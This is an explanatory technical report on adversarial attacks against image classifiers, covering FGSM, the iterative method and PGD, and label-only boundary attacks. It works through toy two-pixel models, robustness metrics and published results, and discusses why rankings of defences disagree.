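# Gradient-based and label-only attacks on image classifiers: how FGSM, its iterative form and boundary attacks respond to changes in the model

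## What an attack sees and how its success is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-workers reported that a very small, well-chosen change to a correctly labelled picture makes these networks give a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In the best-known case, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a network labelled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with high confidence.

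This report covers three ways of finding such a change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and changes every pixel value by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the model's error. The iterative method repeats this in smaller steps. Boundary attacks start from a picture that the model already mislabels and work back towards the original, using only the labels the model returns.

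Engineers have changed models in many ways to stop these attacks, and quite often a change stops one attack completely while another works about as well as before. The explanation starts with what each attacker can see and what the published success figures measure.

### From pixels to a label

CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels. To the network each one is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns the list into one score per class, the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

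$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves order, so this is also the class with the highest logit.

The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. When it is positive the label is right, and when it is negative the label is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes; for the true class against the rest, that means the inputs where the margin is zero. (Some authors use "margin" for a distance. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021), for instance, it is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Here it is always a difference of logits.)

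The running example is a toy model that classifies two-pixel images into two classes. For pixels a and b, the logits are 3a and 4b, so the margin for the first class is 3a − 4b and the decision boundary is the line 3a = 4b. The input (0.6, 0.3) belongs to the first class. Its logits are 1.8 and 1.2, which gives a margin of 0.6. The model therefore classifies it correctly, with a probability of about 0.65 for the first class.

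Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. This is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, which is about 0.44 for this input. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, with the images held fixed. An attacker instead fixes the weights and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, called the input gradient. In the toy model, the margin has gradient (3, −4) everywhere, and the loss at this input has gradient (−1.06, 1.42). Lowering a or raising b therefore increases the loss, and a small change in b has more effect than an equal change in a.

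### Three kinds of access

A white-box attacker has the full model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient at any point. FGSM and the iterative method both need this gradient. In the toy model, the attacker can see immediately from the gradient that *a* should get darker and *b* brighter.

A score-based attacker can only send images to the model and read the probabilities or logits it returns. Each such exchange is a query. The attacker can't see the gradient but can recover it by making small changes to the input. For example, raising a from 0.60 to 0.61 raises the first class's probability, p, from 0.646 to 0.652. With two classes, the margin equals ln(p/(1−p)), so the attacker can calculate that it rose from 0.60 to 0.63, a slope of 3 along a. Testing thousands of pixel values one by one takes many queries. Attackers can instead estimate the gradient from a limited number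 of slightly modified inputs, or make random changes and keep any that lower the true class's score. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes both approaches.

A label-only attacker sees only the predicted label. *GuidedRay* (2026), a recent attack of this type, receives one label per query, has a limited number of queries, and uses no logits, confidence scores, gradients, weights or training data. A step that moves a confidence score from 0.60 to 0.61 gives such an attacker no information, since the label stays the same. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) formalizes this by letting the attacker observe only the sign of a margin-like function. A small step is informative only close to the boundary, where it can flip the sign.

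More information should make an attack stronger, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) rates score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones. An attacker without access to the target's gradients can also use a transfer attack, which computes gradients on a substitute model and tries the resulting images on the target, where they often work too.

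The following sections sort attacks by the signal they use, as Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) did when they introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The literature often groups score-based and label-only attacks together as "black-box", but the difference matters here because a model can give useless scores while still giving good labels.

### How far away the boundary is

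How small a change is depends on how it is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of 1.74. Shifting a single value by 0.5 makes both norms 0.5. Evaluators of CIFAR-10 models usually allow changes of up to 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2, so the first change meets only the L∞ limit and the second meets only the L2 limit.

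For the toy model, we can calculate exactly how far the input (0.6, 0.3) lies from the boundary. If the attacker adds u to a and v to b, the margin changes by 3u − 4v. The input reaches the boundary when the margin has fallen by 0.6.

In L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits what a change of given length can do:

$$|3u - 4v| \le \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2}\,\sqrt{u^2 + v^2} = 5\,\|(u,v)\|_2$$

The change must therefore be at least 0.6/5 = 0.12 long. The change (−0.072, +0.096) has exactly that length. It is perpendicular to the boundary and leads to (0.528, 0.396), where both logits equal 1.584.

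In L∞, neither pixel may move by more than some amount t. The attacker does best by lowering a by t and raising b by t, which reduces the margin by 3t + 4t = 7t. Setting 7t = 0.6 gives t = 0.6/7 ≈ 0.086. Both changes end on the boundary, where the two classes tie, so the attacker needs slightly more to flip the label.

The same method works for every linear classifier. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that the distance equals the size of the margin divided by the "dual norm" of the weights. For L2 distances that is the L2 norm of the weights (here 5), and for L∞ distances it is the sum of their absolute values (here 7). A deep network has a curved boundary and no such formula. Computing the exact distance is usually infeasible, so researchers run attacks and record the smallest distance at which they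 succeed. A success at a given distance proves that the true minimum is no larger, but a failure doesn't prove that it is larger, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example within that distance.

### Two measures of success

The first measure is the share of test images for which the attack finds a perturbation, within a budget ε fixed in advance, that produces a wrong label. The share that the model still labels correctly is its robust accuracy. For the second measure, the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label, with no budget. Experimenters report the typical size of that perturbation, usually the median over the test images.

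Which of them a paper uses depends largely on how the attack works. FGSM takes ε as an input, so counting successes at that ε comes naturally. A boundary attack begins with an image that the model already gets wrong, and every image it keeps after that is wrong as well. Its success rate is 100 per cent from the start, and only the distance improves. This is why *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks without white-box access, treats a fixed perturbation limit as unsuitable for label-only attacks. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, classify the attacks along these lines:

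| Attack | What the attacker uses | Usual measure | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient | successes within ε | L∞ or L2 |
| Iterative method | gradient | successes within ε | L∞ or L2 |
| Boundary Attack | label only | smallest change found | L2 |

Given the smallest change found for each image, an experimenter can count how many fall under a chosen ε to get a success rate. In the other direction, the experimenter can rerun a fixed-budget attack with different values of ε to find the smallest that works, as Brendel and colleagues did with FGSM to compare it with their own attack. Their score is the *squared* L2 distance divided by the number of pixel values, so a figure from their tables, such as 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, needs converting before it is compared with a plain L2 distance. Neither summary number can be calculated from the other alone. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024)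 states that success rates and medians do not allow a direct comparison between the two families of attack.

### Why the rankings disagree

The success rate at a fixed budget and the median distance to the boundary can rank two models differently. Suppose five images lie at distances 0.02, 0.02, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09 from one model's boundary, and all five lie at 0.04 from another's. An attack with a budget of 0.03 can make the first model misclassify two of the images and the second none, so the second looks more robust, whereas the median distances of 0.09 and 0.04 make the first look more robust. Both measurements are correct, but the success rate shows only how many images lie within 0.03 of the boundary, and the median doesn't show how close the most vulnerable images are.

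The two measures can rank real models differently. Dong and colleagues reported both for eight CIFAR-10 models. Under one transfer attack at ε = 8/255, an ordinary network kept 73.3 per cent accuracy and a network trained to resist attacks kept 70.0 per cent. By median distance, the resistant network was ahead, at 0.056 against 0.052. Part of the reason is that the ordinary network was more accurate before the attack, at 92.6 per cent against 87.3. As a share of the images each network initially classified correctly, roughly 79 per cent survived for the ordinary network and 80 per cent for the resistant one, which puts the resistant network narrowly ahead again. I would not base an argument on differences this small, but if only one measure had been reported, one network would have appeared to be the winner.

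The choice of ε matters as much as the choice of measure. Risse and colleagues compared adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, with a method that minimises a provable bound on the loss. At an L∞ budget of 1/255, adversarial training had the lower error rate, 38 per cent of test images against 43. At 8/255 its error rate was much higher than the other method's, 92 per cent against 73. The rankings of newer models also change with ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against ε and comparing whole curves.

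Curves still depend on the norm. A second model with margin 5.5a − 2.7 has the same margin as the toy model, 0.6, at the input (0.6, 0.3). The second model uses only one pixel, so its boundary is 0.6/5.5 ≈ 0.109 away in both norms. The toy model is therefore more robust than the second in L2 (0.12 against 0.109) but less robust in L∞ (0.086 against 0.109). Scionis and colleagues found the same effect on a large scale, where the defence that ranked first in L∞ fell into the bottom half under each of the other three norms they tried.

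Every robustness figure also depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. For the same handwritten-digit network, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports a median L2 distance of 1.15 with its own attack and 3.24 with an older one. The older attack alone would have made the network appear nearly three times as robust.

### What can change while the boundary stays put

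With a perfect attack, both measures would depend only on where the model's decision boundary lies. With a real attack, they also depend on the signal the attack uses to find it, and a model's designer can change that signal without moving the boundary.

Multiplying both logits of the toy model by ten changes the margin to 30a − 40b, which is 6 at the input (0.6, 0.3). The first class's probability rises from 0.65 to 0.998, and the gradient of the loss shrinks to about a fourteenth of its original size. The boundary is still the line 3a = 4b, so the L2 and L∞ distances to it are still 6/50 = 0.12 and 6/70 ≈ 0.086. A label-only attacker would get the same answer to every query as before. Subtracting 0.3 from the original margin instead moves the boundary and halves the L2 distance to 0.06, regardless of what the attacker can see.

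A change inside the model that leaves its decision boundary in place can look like protection. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence may make gradient-based attacks fail without reducing the set of perturbations that would fool the model. For any altered model, we therefore need to find out what changed without moving the boundary, and which attacks depend on the part that changed.

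## The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM partly as an attack that needs little computation and partly as evidence for a theory of why adversarial examples exist, though the theory has held up less well than the attack.

### Deriving the step

Write x for the image, y for its true label, J for the loss and g for the input gradient at x. For a small change η, the loss is approximately a linear function of the change:

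$$J(x+\eta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i$$

The attacker wants the largest possible sum while keeping every |η_i| at or below ε. The L∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so moving one pixel leaves the allowance for the others untouched, and the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The best choice is +ε where g_i is positive and −ε where it is negative:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted rise in loss} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1$$

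FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because it limits the perturbation by the L∞ norm. An L2 limit applies to the combined change across all pixels, so the best step is εg/‖g‖₂, which moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, list this as a separate one-step attack. Programs usually also clip the result to keep every value between 0 and 1, a step that *SORA* (2026) describes, so a pixel that is already black can't get any darker.

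In the two-pixel model, the loss at (0.6, 0.3) has gradient (−1.06, 1.42), so FGSM lowers a and raises b. With ε = 0.1, the new image is (0.5, 0.4). Its logits are 1.5 and 1.6, so the margin is −0.1 and the model misclassifies the image. With ε = 0.08, the margin would be 0.04 and the label would still be correct. No attack could change the label at ε = 0.08, because the decision boundary is 0.086 away in L∞ distance.

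This step changes a linear score with weights w by ε‖w‖₁. Here the change is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, which lowers the margin from 0.6 to −0.1. No other change within the budget lowers the margin further, so FGSM is exact for a linear model with two classes. The loss is slightly curved (the linear estimate of the new loss is 0.69 and the true value is 0.74), but FGSM still maximizes it because the loss rises whenever the margin falls. With three or more classes, the loss gradient mixes the weights of several classes, so FGSM is no longer guaranteed to be exact, even for a linear model.

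The L1 norm also explains how tiny changes can have a large effect. If a linear model has n weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255 give a movement of about 0.96. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel. With weights of equal size, the score would typically move by about 0.017, or 55 times less.

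### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on standard models with no defence. Most of their tests used MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. A maxout network is a neural network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Test images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
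| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6 per cent before the attack. Because it is linear and has two classes, no attack at that budget could raise its error rate above 99 per cent. The figures for the other three models are lower limits, which a better attack might raise.

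The MNIST budget of 0.25 is large by present standards, about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits. Their CIFAR-10 budget applies to images they had rescaled, so it can't be compared directly with a budget on the 0-to-1 scale. The panda photograph better shows how small the change can be, since FGSM altered it with ε = 0.007.

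The fast gradient sign method also worked against some models that one might have expected to resist it. Averaging twelve separately trained maxout networks hardly helped. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1 per cent when the attack targeted all twelve together and 87.9 per cent when it used the gradient from just one. A model trained to reproduce the digits as well as classify them had an error rate of 97.5 per cent. The exception was a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores fall with distance from stored reference points. It misclassified 55.4 per cent of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and attempts to build deeper ones that kept this low confidence in mistakes resulted in high training error.

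On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Kurakin and colleagues reported error rates of 63 to 69 per cent for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Their networks probably misclassified about a fifth of the images before the attack, based on the networks' clean accuracy. Increasing the budget sixteenfold changed the error rate by no more than six points. With a similar one-step attack, which aims at the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.2 per cent at a budget of 8 to 29.5 per cent at 16.

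FGSM can get weaker as its budget grows, because it always uses the whole budget, along a direction computed at the starting point. This can't happen with a perfect attack, since the attacker could still choose the smaller change.

### What the attack needs from the model

FGSM depends on the sign of each gradient component at one point, the original image. It also depends on the loss being close to linear over the whole step, so that a direction that raises the loss at the start still raises it at the end.

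FGSM can work even when some of the signs are wrong. In a linear model, a wrong sign on one pixel reduces the attack's effect by 2ε times the size of that pixel's weight. If all the weights are equally large and a quarter of the signs are wrong, half of the effect remains. This helps explain why FGSM images often work on models other than the one that supplied the gradient. With an ε of 16, Kurakin and colleagues measured 65 per cent error on the Inception v3 network they attacked and 52 per cent on a second copy trained from a different random start.

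The size of the gradient does not affect the FGSM step. Multiplying g by a positive number leaves every sign unchanged, even if the number differs from pixel to pixel. When the toy model's logits are ten times larger, the loss gradient at (0.6, 0.3) shrinks to (−0.074, 0.099). FGSM with ε = 0.1 still arrives at (0.5, 0.4), where the margin is now −1. Making the gradients a million times smaller does not weaken the attack in exact arithmetic, although a computer may round a small enough gradient to zero.

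FGSM doesn't change a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero. If every component of the gradient is zero, FGSM returns the original image.

Curvature can defeat the attack too. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, use a simple bound on the error of the linear estimate. For a function f and a step u,

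$$|f(x+u) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot u| \le \|u\| \, \max_{\|v\| \le \|u\|} \|\nabla f(x+v) - \nabla f(x)\|$$

The estimate is good if the gradient barely changes anywhere within the length of the step, but the bound gives no useful limit on the error when the gradient changes a lot.

A small ripple is enough to break FGSM on the toy model. Suppose the margin becomes

$$3a - 4b + 0.05\,\sin(100(b - 0.3))$$

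The extra ripple term never exceeds 0.05 in size, so it shifts the decision boundary by at most 0.01 in L2 and leaves almost all labels unchanged. But at b = 0.3 its slope is +5, which changes the margin's slope along b from −4 to +1. FGSM now lowers b when it should raise it. With ε = 0.1 it arrives at (0.5, 0.2), where the margin is about 0.73, higher than before the attack. The earlier adversarial example, (0.5, 0.4), is still misclassified, with a margin of about −0.13.

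### The linear explanation and its critics

Szegedy and co-workers guessed in 2013 that adversarial examples arise because networks are very non-linear, and that they sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images. Goodfellow and colleagues later proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, but in a nearly linear function of thousands of inputs, small changes to many inputs add up to a large change in the output.

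"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives the success of FGSM as its first evidence that adversarial examples arise from models' linear behaviour. It also plots a maxout network's logits for one MNIST digit as ε varies along the FGSM direction. The logits followed straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. Among images made against the maxout network that fooled both it and a linear softmax classifier, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time.

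Some theory supports them. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one gradient step flips the output of such a network with high probability. The step is roughly 1/√d times as long as the input, where d is the number of input values; for d = 3,072 that is about 2 per cent. Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to deeper networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Both proofs concern networks with random weights and use an L2 step along the gradient itself rather than its sign. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay as close to linear.

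Linearity may help FGSM work without being the reason that adversarial examples exist. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed that linearity is the reason. They first objected to the εmn argument. Adding pixels increases the attacker's contribution to the score, but it also increases the image's own contribution, so the ratio between them need not change. They trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200. Making the classifiers misclassify 99 per cent of the digits took L2 changes of 4.6 and 31 respectively. Spread evenly over the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel.

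They also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. The right half of each image was black in one class and white in the other, and the left half was noise in both classes. The classifier learned to use only the right half. Pushing an image to the decision boundary therefore turns its right half grey, and a person would also call that image a borderline case.

Their own explanation is that the boundary can tilt along directions in which natural images hardly vary, until it lies very close to the data. Suppose that b equals 0.3 in every natural image. A model with margin 3a − 1.2 and one with margin 3a − 40b + 10.8 then label all natural images identically, so their accuracy on those images is the same. Both have a margin of 0.6 at (0.6, 0.3), but in L∞ distance that point is 0.2 from the first boundary and only 0.014 from the second. Both models are linear, so linearity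 can't explain why the second is more fragile.

The objection about dimension looks weaker now than in 2016. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues shrank large photographs to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks on them. Smaller changes per pixel fooled the networks when the images were larger. For one network trained on photographs of vegetable seeds, the root-mean-square change needed to fool it on 90 per cent of images fell from about 0.0054 to 0.0026. This doesn't quite contradict Tanay and Griffin, who enlarged small digits without adding detail and used linear models. The newer experiment also used an iterative L2 attack, and it can't separate the effects of dimension and network design.

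Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are as linear as the linear explanation assumes. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and their algorithm finds every piece that a straight path crosses. Paths from an image to its FGSM version crossed many pieces. In one comparison on normally trained networks, the median FGSM path crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a path in a random direction. Because neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope, Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared gradients. Along the FGSM path, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250 per cent on average. They concluded that the linear explanation's assumption is false.

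That is strong evidence against a network being linear in a whole neighbourhood of the image. It is weaker evidence against what FGSM requires, which concerns only the slope along the step, and the FGSM images in this test did change the label. In the toy model, FGSM moves in the direction (−1, +1), and the margin's gradient (3, −4) gives a slope of −7. A gradient of (12, 5) gives the same slope, although it differs from the first by 255 per cent of the first one's length. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) makes the same distinction in its proof that a gradient step fools random networks of any large width. The proof needs near-linearity only along the gradient direction.

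FGSM's success shows that the loss often keeps rising along one particular line. Researchers still disagree about why the decision boundary is so close to natural images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that the linear account does not easily explain why iterative attacks beat FGSM, and they suggest a different cause. The set of images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas natural images of a class vary in around 20. Because this set fills so much of the space, almost every image is close to it.

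### Uses in 2025 and 2026

FGSM is still used mainly because it takes only about one forward and one backward pass through the network. This suits adversarial training, where every batch needs fresh adversarial examples. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) covers several current variants, most of which change where the single step starts.

FGSM is also a common first test. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) makes it the main gradient-based check in a security-audit task for AI agents, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) pairs it with PGD in a demonstration for students. *Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome* applies it to brain-network data, which shows that little of the method is specific to images. Papers on new classifiers usually report it beside stronger attacks. For example, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz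 Training* (2026) plots accuracy under FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 for perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.067 and adds a separate L2 attack.

Researchers generally use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four stronger attacks that doesn't include FGSM, to get robustness figures that others will trust. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when AutoAttack's designers retested more than 50 defended models, most of the published robust accuracies were over ten points too high. Weaker tests aren't always misleading, because *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reached nearly the same conclusions with FGSM and PGD combined as with AutoAttack. FGSM alone is less reliable, since it tries only one of the 2^3072 corners of the L∞ box around a CIFAR-10 image when every gradient component is non-zero.

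## The iterative method

FGSM computes its direction once, at the original image, and takes one step of the full allowed size. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended it to the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes a small step, computes the gradient again at the new image, and repeats. Other papers call this method I-FGSM, and PGD is nearly the same attack.

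### The update

The method starts from the original image, so x₀ = x. Each step then computes

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size. The clip keeps every pixel inside both the budget and the valid range. For a pixel with original value x and proposed value x′, the clipped value is

$$\min\{1,\; x+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\varepsilon,\; x'\}\}$$

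With ε = 0.1, a pixel that starts at 0.95 can only end up between 0.85 and 1. The limits depend on the original image and not on the previous step, so a hundred steps can't change a pixel by more than a single FGSM step could.

FGSM is already exact for the linear toy model, where repetition adds nothing. Suppose instead that the effect of pixel b depends on how dark pixel a is, and the margin is

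$$3a + b - 1.5 + 50(a-0.6)(b-0.3)$$

At (0.6, 0.3) this margin is 0.6, as before. It rises with both a and b, so FGSM lowers both. With ε = 0.1 it arrives at (0.5, 0.2), where the margin is 0.7 and the model is further from a mistake than it was at the start. The iterative method with α = 0.025 makes the same error, but only for one step:

| Steps taken | a | b | Slope along b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
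| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | +1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.275 | −0.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.300 | −1.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.325 | −2.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.350 | −4.00 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.375 | −4.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.400 | −4.00 | −0.10 |

Once a is darker, the slope along b is negative, and the method raises b from then on.

Real networks behave like this too. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a linear estimate made there would have predicted a lower loss. But they noted that for small perturbation budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to do nearly as well as the iterative method.

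The iterative method fools undefended networks much more often than FGSM does. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), FGSM fooled an Inception v3 network on 72.3 per cent of images and the iterative method on 100 per cent. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the rates on a ResNet-50 were 49.2 per cent for FGSM and 99.6 per cent for the iterative method, with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

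### Step size and the number of steps

In the example above, four steps of 0.025 add up to exactly ε = 0.1, but they weren't enough because b first moved in the wrong direction and had to reverse. The step size times the number of steps should therefore exceed ε. Kurakin and colleagues used a step of 1 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. That gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16, a few more than are needed to reach the limit ε. They chose this rule heuristically, partly to limit computation.

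Other papers allow more total movement. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) set α to 2ε/40 for 40 steps, so a pixel could cross its whole allowed range. Papers on transfer often use ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel can reach its limit only if every step moves it in the same direction.

With a fixed step, the image may also jump back and forth across a maximum of the loss, because every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full α even when the image is close to the maximum. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, explain this by rewriting the sign step as an ordinary gradient step whose size, for each pixel, is α divided by the absolute value of the gradient. This step size grows as the gradient shrinks near a maximum, whereas standard proofs of convergence require it to shrink.

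### Where the method gets stuck

The iterative method can also fail on the rippled margin on which FGSM failed, 3a − 4b + 0.05 sin(100(b − 0.3)). Starting from (0.6, 0.3) with steps of 0.01, it lowers b to 0.29. The slope in b has the opposite sign there, so the next step returns b to 0.30, and b keeps alternating between these two values. Pixel a correctly reaches 0.5, but the margin stays at about 0.3, although (0.5, 0.4) is an adversarial example within the budget.

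The outcome depends on both the starting point and the step size. From (0.6, 0.31), steps of 0.01 raise b to 0.36, after which it alternates between 0.35 and 0.36 with the margin at about 0.05. Steps of 0.02 from the same point jump over this local maximum of the loss and reach (0.5, 0.4), where the margin is −0.13. Smaller steps follow the loss more closely, so they can get stuck at a local maximum.

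If every component of the loss gradient is exactly zero at the original image, the iterative method never moves, because each step leaves the image unchanged and the next step computes the same zero gradient. The method needs a usable gradient at every point it visits, whereas FGSM needs one only at the original image. Starting from a random point within the perturbation limit can help, but only if the loss isn't flat everywhere within that limit.

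### PGD, random starts and restarts

In optimisation, projected gradient descent (PGD) means taking a gradient step and then moving to the nearest allowed point. For an L∞ budget, that point is the clipped image, so BIM is equivalent to the L∞ version of PGD, as the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes. The main practical difference is that Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the budget. Some later papers reserve the name PGD for runs with a random start, and others use it with or without one. In this report, PGD means the iterative sign method, usually with a random start.

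An attacker can also restart from several random points and needs only one run to succeed. In the rippled model with steps of 0.01, a run succeeds only if b starts above 0.369. If b is equally likely to start anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, about 15 per cent of runs succeed, so 20 independent runs of 20 steps each would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding an adversarial example.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs reached maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find maxima with much higher loss.

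Similar losses don't make restarts useless, because a small difference can decide the label of an image close to the boundary. The same paper measured the accuracy that remained on two networks trained on PGD examples. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same as a whole FGSM attack, so the cost is the number of steps times the number of runs:

| Test images | Attack | Forward and backward passes (pairs) | Accuracy left |
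|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| | 40 steps, 1 run | 40 | 93.2% |
| | 100 steps, 1 run | 100 | 91.8% |
| | 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| | 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

On MNIST, using two thousand times as much computation lowered accuracy by only 6.3 percentage points, though that more than doubled the error rate. Restarts can run in parallel, unlike the steps of a single run. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) says that restarts are especially useful against models trained for robustness.

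More steps do not necessarily make a stronger attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, and such small steps don't give better results. They then designed an attack that adjusts its own step size. The choice of loss also mattered. Under the fixed-step version of PGD that did best most often, the defended models kept an average accuracy of 54.8 per cent when the attack maximised the cross-entropy and 50.4 per cent when it minimised the margin. This limits what the clustering of losses can prove, since a run can reach as high a cross-entropy as any other and still fail to find an input that the model misclassifies.

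Minimising the margin can also send an attack in the wrong direction. With one pixel and three classes, the two wrong classes may lie in opposite directions. A run moves towards whichever has the higher score at its starting point, even if only the other is within the budget. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) gives an example in which two random starts succeed only 25 per cent of the time, while two runs, each aimed at a different wrong class, always succeed.

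### Aiming at the least likely class

Kurakin and colleagues had already tried aiming at a particular class, for a different reason. ImageNet has many similar classes, and an attack that only raises the loss may turn one breed of sled dog into another. To get more interesting mistakes, such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane, they chose the class that the network considered least likely for the original image, y_LL, and moved towards it:

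$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{LL}))\big)$$

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants a *low* loss for the chosen class. In their second paper of 2016, Kurakin and colleagues compared this variant with the basic one on an undefended Inception v3, which misclassified 21.7 per cent of unaltered images:

| Budget ε (0-to-255 scale) | Error, basic variant | Error, least-likely-class variant |
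|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 94.5% |
| 8 | 73.6% | 98.2% |
| 16 | 74.1% | 99.3% |

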